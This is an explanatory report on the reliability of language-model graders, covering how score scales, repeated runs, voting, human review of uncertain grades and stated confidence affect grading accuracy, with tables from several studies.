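The main experiment covered 2,284 responses from six benchmarks. The table shows the average normalized score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. It then shows, for MATH-500 (mathematics problems), Arena-Hard and IFEval (which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions), the share of responses whose normalized score differed by more than 10 points from their score on the 0–5 scale.

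| Scale | Arena-Hard average | MATH-500, differ by >10 | Arena-Hard, differ by >10 | IFEval, differ by >10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – | – | – |
| 0 to 1 | 94.9 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| 0 to 50 | 94.8 | 4.8% | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 24.2% |
| 0 to 1000 | 93.9 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 20.7% |
| 3 to 15 | 94.3 | 8.4% | 9.4% | 27.7% |
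| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 9.0% | 23.4% | 32.2% |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 5.2% | 5.0% | 21.4% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 8.6% | 7.2% | 25.7% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 8.8% | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 94.9 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 25.5% |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 94.5 | 9.6% | 7.6% | 28.8% |

Across all six benchmarks and twelve alternative scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores on the narrow scales with unusual limits differed most, but even switching from 0–5 to the familiar 0–10 moved a fifth of the IFEval scores by more than 10 points.

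Some of these differences may have nothing to do with the scale. The experiment did not repeat the grading on an unchanged scale, so we can't tell how many scores would have moved anyway. The large gaps between scales on the same benchmark are better evidence that the scale matters. On Arena-Hard, 28.8% of scores moved on the 0.74–1.48 scale but only 6.2% on the 0–10 scale, and ordinary run-to-run variation would not explain that gap.

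### Why a 7.0 became an 80

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the limits more systematically and found two scales that went badly wrong. One ran from 6.2 to 7.2. GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because 7.0 is a more natural top mark than 7.2. The conversion makes this an 80:

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 80

On the 0–5 scale, the model gave the maximum of 5 in 78.9% of cases, and on the 6.0–7.0 scale it gave the maximum of 7.0 in 77.9% of cases. Both scores were converted to 100. The model also gave 7.0 to most responses on the 6.2–7.2 scale, where 7.0 is below the maximum.

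The other bad scale ran from 3.7 to 4.7. The most common score on it was 4.6, which converts to 90. Unusual limits did not always cause problems. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often wrote 2.0, but that is close enough to the maximum to convert to about 95.

When converted to a 0–100 scale, 81.5% of the scores given on the 6.2–7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–100 scale. The paper also reports that 57.7% differed by more than 20 points, which is probably too high. A score of 7.0 converts to 80, exactly 20 points below 100, so it should not count as differing from 100 by more than 20. But ordinary computer arithmetic gives 7.0 − 6.2 as slightly less than 0.8, which makes the difference slightly more than 20. This error could explain why the 57.7% figure is so close to the share of scores that were 7.0.

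As the researchers widened the 0.74–1.48 scale by raising its maximum to 15.74, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from the 0–100 result fell from 16.0% to 9.6%.

### Which tasks and graders were most affected

Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks of open-ended responses, WildBench and WritingBench, and divided the eight benchmarks into tasks with checkable answers and tasks that call for more judgment. An average of 11.8% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the 0–5 result on the checkable tasks, compared with 19.9% on the others.

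| Benchmark | Group | Average share that differ by >10 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Checkable answer | 7.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Checkable answer | 11.8% |
| GPQA Main (expert-level science) | Checkable answer | 13.4% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | Checkable answer | 14.6% |
| Arena-Hard | Judgment | 9.9% |
| WritingBench | Judgment | 20.7% |
| WildBench | Judgment | 23.1% |
| IFEval | Judgment | 26.0% |

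The division is less clear than it looks from the averages. Arena-Hard was more stable than three of the four benchmarks with checkable answers. IFEval, the least stable, consists of explicit instructions, so it could reasonably be put in the other group. Moving it there would narrow the gap from about 8 percentage points to about 3.

The choice of grader made a much larger difference. Seventeen models graded the AIME and GPQA responses on the 0–5 scale and the 0.74–1.48 scale. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

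| Grader | Differ by >10 | Differ by >20 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 4.9% | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7% | 12.1% | 0.919 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 14.1% | 0.841 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7% | 2.5% | 0.930 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.7% | 3.3% | 0.913 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 38.7% | 19.0% | 0.900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1% | 10.2% | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.0% | 86.1% | 0.875 |
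| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.888 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.696 |

Stronger graders were usually more stable, but Qwen3-8B was more stable than Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-70B separated correct from incorrect responses fairly well, yet nearly all its scores moved by more than 10 points. So even when a grader has a good AUROC, an 80 on one scale may not be comparable to an 80 on another.

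The language of the prompt also mattered, especially on unusual scales. On Arena-Hard with the 0.74–1.48 scale, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 28.8% with an English grading prompt, 53.8% with a Korean one and 63.8% with a Chinese one. With the 0–10 scale, the share stayed between 5% and 7% in all three languages.

Changing the scale affected rankings much less than individual scores. GPT-5-mini graded responses from eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, using six of the scales. On Arena-Hard, the 0.74–1.48 scale lowered the average score by 9.8 points, but the order of the eight models never changed on either benchmark. Someone who only wants to know which model is best may not notice the problem, but a school with a pass mark of 85 would fail many more students after changing the scale.

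### Telling the grader what the maximum means

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The first listed every permitted score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The second told the grader to give the maximum for a perfect answer, the minimum for a completely incorrect one, and scores in between for partly correct ones. The table shows how many scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from the 0–5 result.

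| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Meaning of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA Main | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the maximum nearly solved the problem for MATH-500, where the grader then gave the top score of 7.2 to 95.4% of responses, but on Arena-Hard only 24.2% received it. Open-ended requests, unlike mathematics problems, rarely have one perfect answer. The new instruction may also have made the grader stricter. On the ordinary 0–5 scale, the Arena-Hard responses averaged 97.4 after conversion, so the grader was giving top marks without requiring perfection. For open-ended work, it would make more sense to describe what a top response must contain than to call it perfect.

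### How many levels graders use

A 0–100 scale offers 101 scores, but graders leave most of them unused. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano score 15,406 responses using several scoring formats. On the 0–100 scale, each model used 33 to 37 different scores, and between 75% and nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of those DeepSeek gave.

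Even the count of 33 to 37 is too generous, because it treats a score used once the same as one used thousands of times. The researchers therefore calculated an effective number of levels:

effective levels = 1 / Σ p²

Here p is the share of responses that received each score. If a grader uses five scores equally often, the result is 5. If it gives half the responses a 4, a quarter a 3 and a quarter a 5, the result is 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7. The sum in the formula is also the chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same score.

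By this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to one with 7 to 10 equally used levels, or 9 to 12 by a related measure. The 1–5 scale was equivalent to one with 3.3 to 4.4. The longer scale thus provided two to three times as many useful levels, although it had twenty times as many possible scores.

Those extra levels still matter when the grader picks the best response to each prompt. With an accept-or-reject verdict, two or more responses tied for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts. The 1–5 scale reduced this to 60% to 66%, and the 0–100 scale to 40% to 47%. The 0–100 scores also matched an earlier set of GPT-4 scores more closely for all three graders, though this is agreement with another model, not with people. When Gondara and colleagues trained new models on the selected responses, they found no reliable difference between the formats.

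These results apply to graders whose software always picks the most probable token. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, would give almost continuous values even on a 1–5 scale, so a user with access to those probabilities has less need for a long scale.

### Agreement with people on short and long scales

Scores with fewer ties are not necessarily closer to human scores. Li and colleagues had panels of students and models score every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by intraclass correlation, was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

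This is weak evidence for always using 0–5. The 0–100 scale was almost as good overall and better on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, while 0–10 was best on MT-Bench. Each of these comparisons used only 25 items. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared ranges rather than numbers of levels.

The human raters may also have been partly responsible for the low result on the 0–10 scale. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The men's scores also moved further from the models' scores than the women's did. With a different twelve students, the 0–10 scale might not have come last.

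*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) compared scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points. Five models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. The study also varied whether the model could use decimals and whether the scale included negative numbers. Changing any one of these features moved a text's score up or down by about a tenth of the scale on average, and moved about 20% of the texts from one third of the scale to another.

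Like the thirteen-scale experiment, this one didn't repeat the grading on an unchanged scale, so some of this movement may be ordinary variation, but the effect of negative numbers on toxicity scores is too large for that. When decimals were allowed, the models placed 47% to 52% of comments in the top third of scales centered on zero, but only 12% to 22% in the top third of scales without negative numbers. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", even when the scale started at −5. A zero in the middle makes sense for sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, and only 8% to 10% of the reviews changed category when the scale changed.

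A detailed rubric did not make the scores more stable across scales, and extra reasoning helped only slightly. No single scale length agreed best with human labels in every task. For sentiment, the 3-point scales without decimals had the lowest correlations, between 0.87 and 0.90, while other scales reached as high as 0.95. For political leaning, the longest scales did worse than the shortest, but this comparison favored short scales because the labels had only three categories. These labels also described the news outlet rather than the individual sentence.

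### Choosing a scale

The experiments give the clearest evidence against using odd decimal limits, using negative numbers on a scale that measures how much of something is present, and changing scales during a comparison. Scores from different scales are not equivalent even after conversion to the same range. Explaining what the maximum score means is an easy improvement, particularly when answers can be fully correct.

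The results on scale length are mixed. Wang and colleagues favor a longer scale because it produced fewer conflicts. Gondara and colleagues got fewer ties from the 0–100 scale, but they recommend either that or a 1–5 scale over an accept-or-reject verdict. Li and colleagues found slightly better agreement with people on the 0–5 scale. These results are compatible because a grader can rank responses better while its scores move further from the human marks. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range varied by grader and dataset, which is another reason not to use one range everywhere.

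A 0–100 scale or an expected score is the better starting point for choosing the best of several responses. When marks must match a teacher's, a short scale with a description of each level is easier to check, and the teacher can use the same scale. If the choice of scale matters, the tester can have the grader score a sample on two scales and keep the one whose scores are closer to expert marks.

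## What happens when the same answer is graded again

Suppose a language model grades the same proof many times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the proof contains one doubtful step. In 30% of runs the model treats the step as a fatal flaw and gives a 0. In the other 70% it does not flag the step and gives a 10. The average score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, although no run gives a 7. The standard deviation is 10 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6 points.

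Averaging several runs gives a steadier score. The average typically differs from the long-run average by about one standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 4.6 points and nine runs, the standard error is 4.6 / 3, or about 1.5 points. A majority vote over nine runs would give a 10 about 90% of the time.

Neither result is necessarily the right grade. If the step is fatal, the proof deserves a 0, and more runs only make a wrong 7 or 10 easier to reproduce. If the step is valid, the vote is right and the average is too low. The split is still useful because it points to a specific disagreement. Someone who sees it can read one explanation of each kind and check the step.

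### Do real scores split like this?

The pattern of 0s and 10s is still a hypothesis, because the studies of repeated grading described below report summary figures, not the distribution of scores for a single answer. Some of their findings fit the hypothesis. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced a proof grader that combines five runs, and examined 50 solutions on which two of the five runs differed from the human score by at least two points. The grader often treated a fatal logical error as a minor gap in justification. If it makes this mistake in only some runs, the scores for one proof will be far apart.

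Large jumps also appear in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), where a model scored 312 computer-generated outputs three times each. The outputs were eight successive versions of each of 39 tables. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the highest and lowest scores differed by 10 points or more for about one in twenty, and the largest difference was 25. Three scores per output are too few to show two peaks, but they show that a grader can be consistent on most answers and vary widely on a few. The top-scoring version or versions stayed the same across all three rounds for only 41% of the tables.

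*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured peaks directly, using the probabilities that a model gives to each possible score. Its measure is the smallest amount of probability that must be added to leave a single peak, divided by the new total. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, raising the middle value to 0.3 is enough, so the result is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. The imaginary proof grader would get 0.73. Finer scales produced more peaks, though on the longest scale this was largely because the model preferred certain numbers. There were fewer peaks when the model wrote out its reasoning, but repeated runs could still disagree, since each may follow a different explanation.

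Some graders give nearly the same score each time. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded a set of exams four times, making a separate yes-or-no decision on each criterion. On average, a student's highest and lowest totals differed by only 1.06 points out of 40. On most criteria for equations, coordinates and numerical values, all four runs produced the same decision for more than 96% of students. On two criteria for a geometry proof, where the model had to judge whether an argument was sufficient, the figures were 88% and 92%. Adding up many small decisions also makes the total more stable, because one changed decision cannot turn a full mark into a zero.

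### Flip rate

For verdicts such as "A is better", the flip rate can be written as a formula:

flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict / all runs)

The flip rate is the share of runs in which a grader departs from its most common verdict on a question. If it prefers answer A in 43 of 50 runs, its flip rate is 14%. Across the two models that Yagubyan tested, with 50 runs per question, the average was 13.6%, but few questions were close to that average. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, while each model had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict appeared in only 22 of the 50 runs. A rate above 50% was possible because the models could also declare a tie.

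Yagubyan calls this distribution "bimodal", meaning a mix of steady and unsteady questions, not two peaks in the scores for one answer. Some of the flips may not be due to chance, because the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A model that favors whichever answer comes first would tend to change its verdict when the order changed.

### Intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation compares real differences between answers with the variation between repeated gradings. In its simplest form it is:

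intraclass correlation = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between repeats)

Yagubyan's pointwise scores had a correlation of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, where 1 means that every repeat gives the same score. When the paper pooled both models, 44.7% of the variance in scores was within questions. That is more than the 42% and 23% implied by the separate correlations, possibly because pooling counts steady disagreement between the two models as noise.

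All these figures depend heavily on which answers the models graded. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, and both sets averaged over 9 out of 10. The variance between repeats was only about 0.36 (a standard deviation of 0.6 points), but the variance between questions was barely larger, at about 0.44. If the same models graded a class whose marks had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the variance between answers would be 6.25. With the same noise, the intraclass correlation would be 6.25 / (6.25 + 0.36), or about 0.95, because the noise would be a smaller share of the total variance. In practice the noise might also grow, since scores near 10 have little room to rise and lower scores have more.

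An intraclass correlation from one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to another set. The standard deviation between repeated scores of the same answer is easier to apply to other sets. Based on the standard deviation in this experiment, a single score is uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction, so an answer scored 9 may be no better than one scored 8.

### Dependability over several repeats

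Dependability extends the same idea to an average of k gradings. If all the error is random and independent between runs, averaging divides its variance by k:

dependability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance / k)

Averaging three gradings of the same answer would raise GPT-4o-mini's reliability from 0.58 to 0.80, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.93. But some errors recur in every grading, and averaging does not reduce them.

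*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring by several models, separated these sources. Differences between essays and their prompts had a variance of 14,552, in squared score points. Differences in severity between the models added 4,048, their disagreements about particular essays added 3,471, and repeated scoring added only 1,877. For an average of k gradings by one of these models, those figures give:

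dependability = 14,552 / (14,552 + 4,048 + 3,471 + 1,877 / k)

A single grading has a dependability of about 0.61, and the average of ten has about 0.65. More repeats would not raise it above 0.66, because averaging cannot remove a model's overall severity or its consistent tendency to score a particular essay high or low. In this case, using a second model would be a better use of money than running the first one ten times.

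### How many votes a verdict needs

To find out how many votes are enough, Yagubyan drew random samples from each question's 50 verdicts and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. Three votes matched about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes on average.

The number of votes needed varied between questions. On the 14 steadiest questions, three votes reached 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. Probability explains the difference. If a grader prefers A in 90% of runs, the majority of three votes is A about 97% of the time. If it prefers A in 60% of runs, the majority of 11 votes is A only about 75% of the time.

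A fixed number of votes is therefore too many for easy questions and too few for hard ones. Yagubyan suggests a first round of 5 to 10 votes, followed by 20 to 50 on the questions that remain close. If the votes are still almost evenly split, calling the result a tie seems more sensible than collecting more.

The paper sometimes calls the minority verdicts "incorrect", but the experiment had no human verdicts to compare them with. The majority verdict from 11 votes usually matches the model's majority verdict from 50, which may still be wrong.

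### Why a benchmark average can be stable when single grades are not

Random changes in both directions largely cancel out over many answers. At the flip rates Yagubyan measured, about 14 verdicts in a 100-question benchmark would differ from the grader's usual ones. Some of these flips would add wins and others would remove them, so if the flips are independent, the total number of wins would typically vary by only about three.

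*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, shows the effect on a larger scale. GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's average score, which can range from 0 to 1, varied by at most 0.0017, but between 10% and 14% of the individual answers did not get the same score every time.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a benchmark for the German public sector, which it used to evaluate 39 models on tasks such as summarizing documents and answering questions. As a test, the grader, GPT-4o mini, scored 200 samples per task ten times. The scores for a single sample had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a 0–1 scale, depending on the measure. Dividing 0.05 by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of about 0.0035 for the average, and a 95% confidence interval about 0.014 wide.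 The published intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the gaps between neighbors in the ranking. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. Scores from three different graders had a standard deviation two to four times as large as repeated scores from one grader.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on several grading tasks. In one task, SummaC, the model decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each model's agreement with itself. The table compares this with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries. The number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

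| Model | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen's accuracy hardly changed between runs, although individual labels did change. If the two labels were equally common, an alpha of 0.79 would mean that two runs disagreed on about one summary in ten, and an alpha of 0.33 would mean they disagreed on about one in three. A researcher who compared only accuracy between runs would miss most of this disagreement.

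Agreement was lower on MT-Bench, where the models chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie. Qwen was again the most consistent, with an alpha of 0.56, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On a third benchmark, SummEval, the models' scores for a summary's fluency were much less repeatable than Qwen's and DeepSeek's scores for its coherence or factual consistency. Alpha and the intraclass correlation both fall when most answers deserve nearly the same score, so a low value of either doesn't always mean that the scores changed much between runs.

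### What temperature 0 changes

Even at temperature 0, rounding differences can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely, so a grader may give the same score every time on clear cases but vary on borderline ones. Dalerci and colleagues saw scores vary between runs despite using temperature 0 and a fixed seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable.

In Yagubyan's test at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and its verdicts on one of them split evenly. Yagubyan suspects the cause is small differences in how OpenAI's servers process requests. If the test also shuffled the order of the answers, as the main experiment did, a strong preference for the first answer would also produce an even split.

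A repeatable grade can also differ from the most common grade. At temperature 0 the model writes a single explanation, but most of the others it could have written may lead to a different score. With the imaginary proof, the model might give a 10 every time at temperature 0, which would hide the 30% of explanations in which it calls the step fatal.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes grading worse, but the differences in their table are only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the ordinary spread between runs. Temperature 0 is reasonable for a single grade where the model allows it. Taking the majority of three runs gave a clearer gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points, but this requires some randomness, since a vote among identical answers changes nothing.

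### Sending the uncertain grades to a person

Disagreement between runs can also show which grades need checking. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (*Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, 2026), using a method they call SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation). Three small OpenAI models graded 46 students' answers to 130 programming exercises and open questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

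Each model graded every answer 20 times. The most common score became the grade, and the share of runs that gave it became the measure of certainty. If 13 of the 20 runs gave 0.75, the grade was 0.75 with a certainty of 0.65. Grades with a certainty below 0.7 went to a person. This measure comes from the model's repeated scores, unlike the confidence figure that a model writes beside its grade.

The researchers used the first of five assignments to choose the threshold and the other four to test it. They simulated human review by replacing each uncertain grade with a score from one of four people who had already graded the answers. The most common score among these four also served as the correct grade, so the simulation probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A new reviewer would agree with that grade less often than someone who had helped to set it.

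Grades from a single grading were too low on average, and voting reduced this error but did not remove it. Even with a majority vote across all three models, at least one student's grade was 3.2 points too low on the Dutch ten-point scale. When humans reviewed the uncertain cases, no grade from the combined models was more than 0.4 points outside the range given by the human graders, and 84% to 91% of grades fell inside it.

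Human review helped less when only one model did the grading, because many wrong grades had unanimous or nearly unanimous votes and never reached a person. Korthals and colleagues found that combining the models separated right grades from wrong ones much better. An error that one model makes in all 20 runs may show up as a disagreement when two other models grade the same answer. The combined models saved less human grading time, typically between 26% and 58%, while single models often saved over 80%, partly because more of their errors went unreviewed.

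Vote share ignores how far apart the scores are. Twelve votes for 0 and eight for 1 give the same certainty as twelve for 0.5 and eight for 0.75, although the first split is far more serious. A measure based on distance from the most common score helped to predict errors, but it did not improve on vote share alone. With only five possible scores, the measures were closely related, so the result may not hold on a scale from 0 to 100.

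The experiments also included ways to make the runs more varied. Shuffling the rubric and asking the model to play a strict or lenient grader had little effect, and translating the prompt into other languages made the weakest model worse. Making that model's output more random helped, but only when its grades from several runs were combined by vote.

In a later test, the larger model GPT-5 graded the same four assignments seven times. The table shows the share of students whose overall course grade fell within the human range. The mixed group consists of GPT-5 and two weaker models from other companies.

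| Grader | One run | Majority vote | Vote plus human review | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 78% | 87% | about 93% |
| Mixed group | – | 24% | 96% | about 40% |

The paper suggests that strong reasoning models may make human review unnecessary. However, GPT-5's single-run grades fell outside the human range for about a quarter of the students. They were never more than half a point outside it, but that matters to anyone near a pass mark. GPT-5 was also so consistent that voting flagged few of its mistakes. Including the two weaker models made the majority vote much worse, but their disagreement exposed some of those mistakes.

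Repeated grading can save human time without replacing the human if the grader's errors vary from run to run. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), which examined student answers about music, found little benefit from taking the median of several runs because the first run was already stable. A pilot of a few dozen answers would show whether the runs disagree often enough for extra ones to be worth paying for.

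### Arguing for every grade

Plain voting gives a rare but correct objection little weight. Ospanov and colleagues tried an alternative, MABGrader, for grading olympiad proofs. It is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and using the best one so far. MABGrader treats each of the eight grades from 0 to 7 as a machine.

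First, the model writes a justification for every grade. It then acts as a judge and rates from 1 to 5 how fair a grade and its justification are, and the software converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1. After trying every grade once, the software chooses the next grade to rate by finding the highest value of:

average reward + c × √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of the current round, n is the number of times the grade has been rated, and c controls how strongly the method favors less-tested grades. The researchers used c = 0.25 and 16 rounds. Suppose that by round 12 a grade of 5 has four ratings with an average reward of 0.75, while a grade of 3 has one rating with a reward of 0.5. The formula gives about 1.03 for the 5 and 1.06 for the 3, so the method chooses the 3 for another rating despite its lower average. As ratings accumulate, the second term shrinks and the average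 reward matters more.

The researchers compared the method with a single run and with a 16-run vote on their 48 proofs with planted errors. The table uses the prompt that gave the best voting results overall. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with the experts. Bias is the average number of points by which the model graded too high, so a negative value means it graded too low.

| Model | Agreement: one run | Agreement: vote | Agreement: MABGrader | Bias: vote | Bias: MABGrader |
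|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 2.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.89 | −0.98 |

Voting barely improved on a single run. MABGrader improved agreement for three of the four models and greatly reduced their tendency to grade too high. One plausible reason is that it makes the model generate arguments for low grades it would rarely give on its own, so flaws that few ordinary runs would mention are considered.

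The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which makes the 16 runs similar and leaves little for a vote to correct. MABGrader also writes eight justifications before its 16 rounds of rating, so it uses more computation than the vote. Because the same model writes and rates the justifications, an error it cannot recognize will survive both stages.

The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which olympiads provide but most other grading tasks do not. It is promising for competition mathematics but unproven elsewhere, and it still needs to be tested on more than 48 proofs and against a vote among more varied runs.

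## How well stated confidence predicts a correct grade

A grader can give a confidence figure in the same reply as its grade, whereas a vote share requires several runs. Grades with lower confidence figures are somewhat more likely to be wrong, but most wrong grades also come with high figures. A teacher who re-marked only the low-confidence grades would therefore miss most of the errors.

### Three measures of a confidence figure

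Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts the grades into bins by confidence, usually ten bins that are each 0.1 wide. In each bin, the tester finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of grades that are right, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

calibration error = Σ (grades in bin / all grades) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

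The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), used earlier for graders' scores, can also measure how well stated confidence ranks grades. The curve shows how many right and wrong grades a user accepts as the confidence threshold falls. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right grade has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Coverage at a 10% error rate is the largest share of grades a user can accept, starting with the most confident, with at most 10% of the accepted grades wrong.

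Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers and grade 75 correctly. Grader A states 0.95 confidence in every grade, while Grader B states 0.95 confidence in 60 grades and 0.85 in the other 40.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Grades at 0.95 | 100, of which 75 are right | 60, of which 57 are right |
| Grades at 0.85 | none | 40, of which 18 are right |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.82 |
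| Coverage at 10% error | 0% | 60% |

Grader A's calibration error is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong grade is a tie. Its coverage is zero because any threshold accepts either all 100 grades, 25 of which are wrong, or none. Grader B's calibration error is almost as large, but a teacher can accept its 60 most confident grades and expect only three errors.

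Assigning a confidence of 0.75 to every grade would cut grader A's calibration error to zero without improving its AUROC. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that converting confidence figures in a way that preserves their order never changes the AUROC or the coverage. Such a conversion can therefore correct poor calibration but not poor ranking.

A model's confidence estimates can also be badly calibrated and still help separate the problems it solves from those it doesn't. In an experiment outside grading, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's estimates of its chance of solving 87 open conjectures with its results. The estimates averaged 62% and the model solved 10%, a calibration error of about 0.51. The AUROC was still 0.71, higher than most of the grader results reported below.

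### Seven models and three sets of student answers

The most direct test of confidence in grading is *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), in which seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters decided whether student answers met individual rubric items. The answers came from RiceChem (long chemistry explanations), SciEntsBank (short science answers) and Beetle (answers of about ten words on electric circuits). Human labels gave the correct yes-or-no decision.

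The researchers compared three sources of confidence: the model's stated confidence from 1 to 10, the majority's share of the votes when the model graded the answer five times, and the probability of the "yes" or "no" token. Each cell in the table gives the results in that order. The small group has three models and the large group has four.

| Models and dataset | Calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at 10% error |
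|---|---|---|---|
| Small, RiceChem | 0.162 / 0.229 / 0.212 | 0.593 / 0.575 / 0.565 | 0.5% / 0.0% / 0.6% |
| Small, SciEntsBank | 0.208 / 0.227 / 0.215 | 0.588 / 0.561 / 0.577 | 9.4% / 0.3% / 8.7% |
| Small, Beetle | 0.221 / 0.264 / 0.251 | 0.570 / 0.571 / 0.557 | 3.4% / 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Large, RiceChem | 0.150 / 0.218 / 0.250 | 0.612 / 0.563 / 0.644 | 3.8% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Large, SciEntsBank | 0.121 / 0.198 / 0.215 | 0.639 / 0.550 / 0.657 | 31.0% / 0.4% / 19.8% |
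| Large, Beetle | 0.156 / 0.249 / 0.262 | 0.635 / 0.539 / 0.618 | 16.6% / 0.1% / 1.2% |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in every row. Its average was 0.166, compared with 0.229 for vote share and 0.235 for token probability. Vote share also needed five times as many runs as stated confidence.

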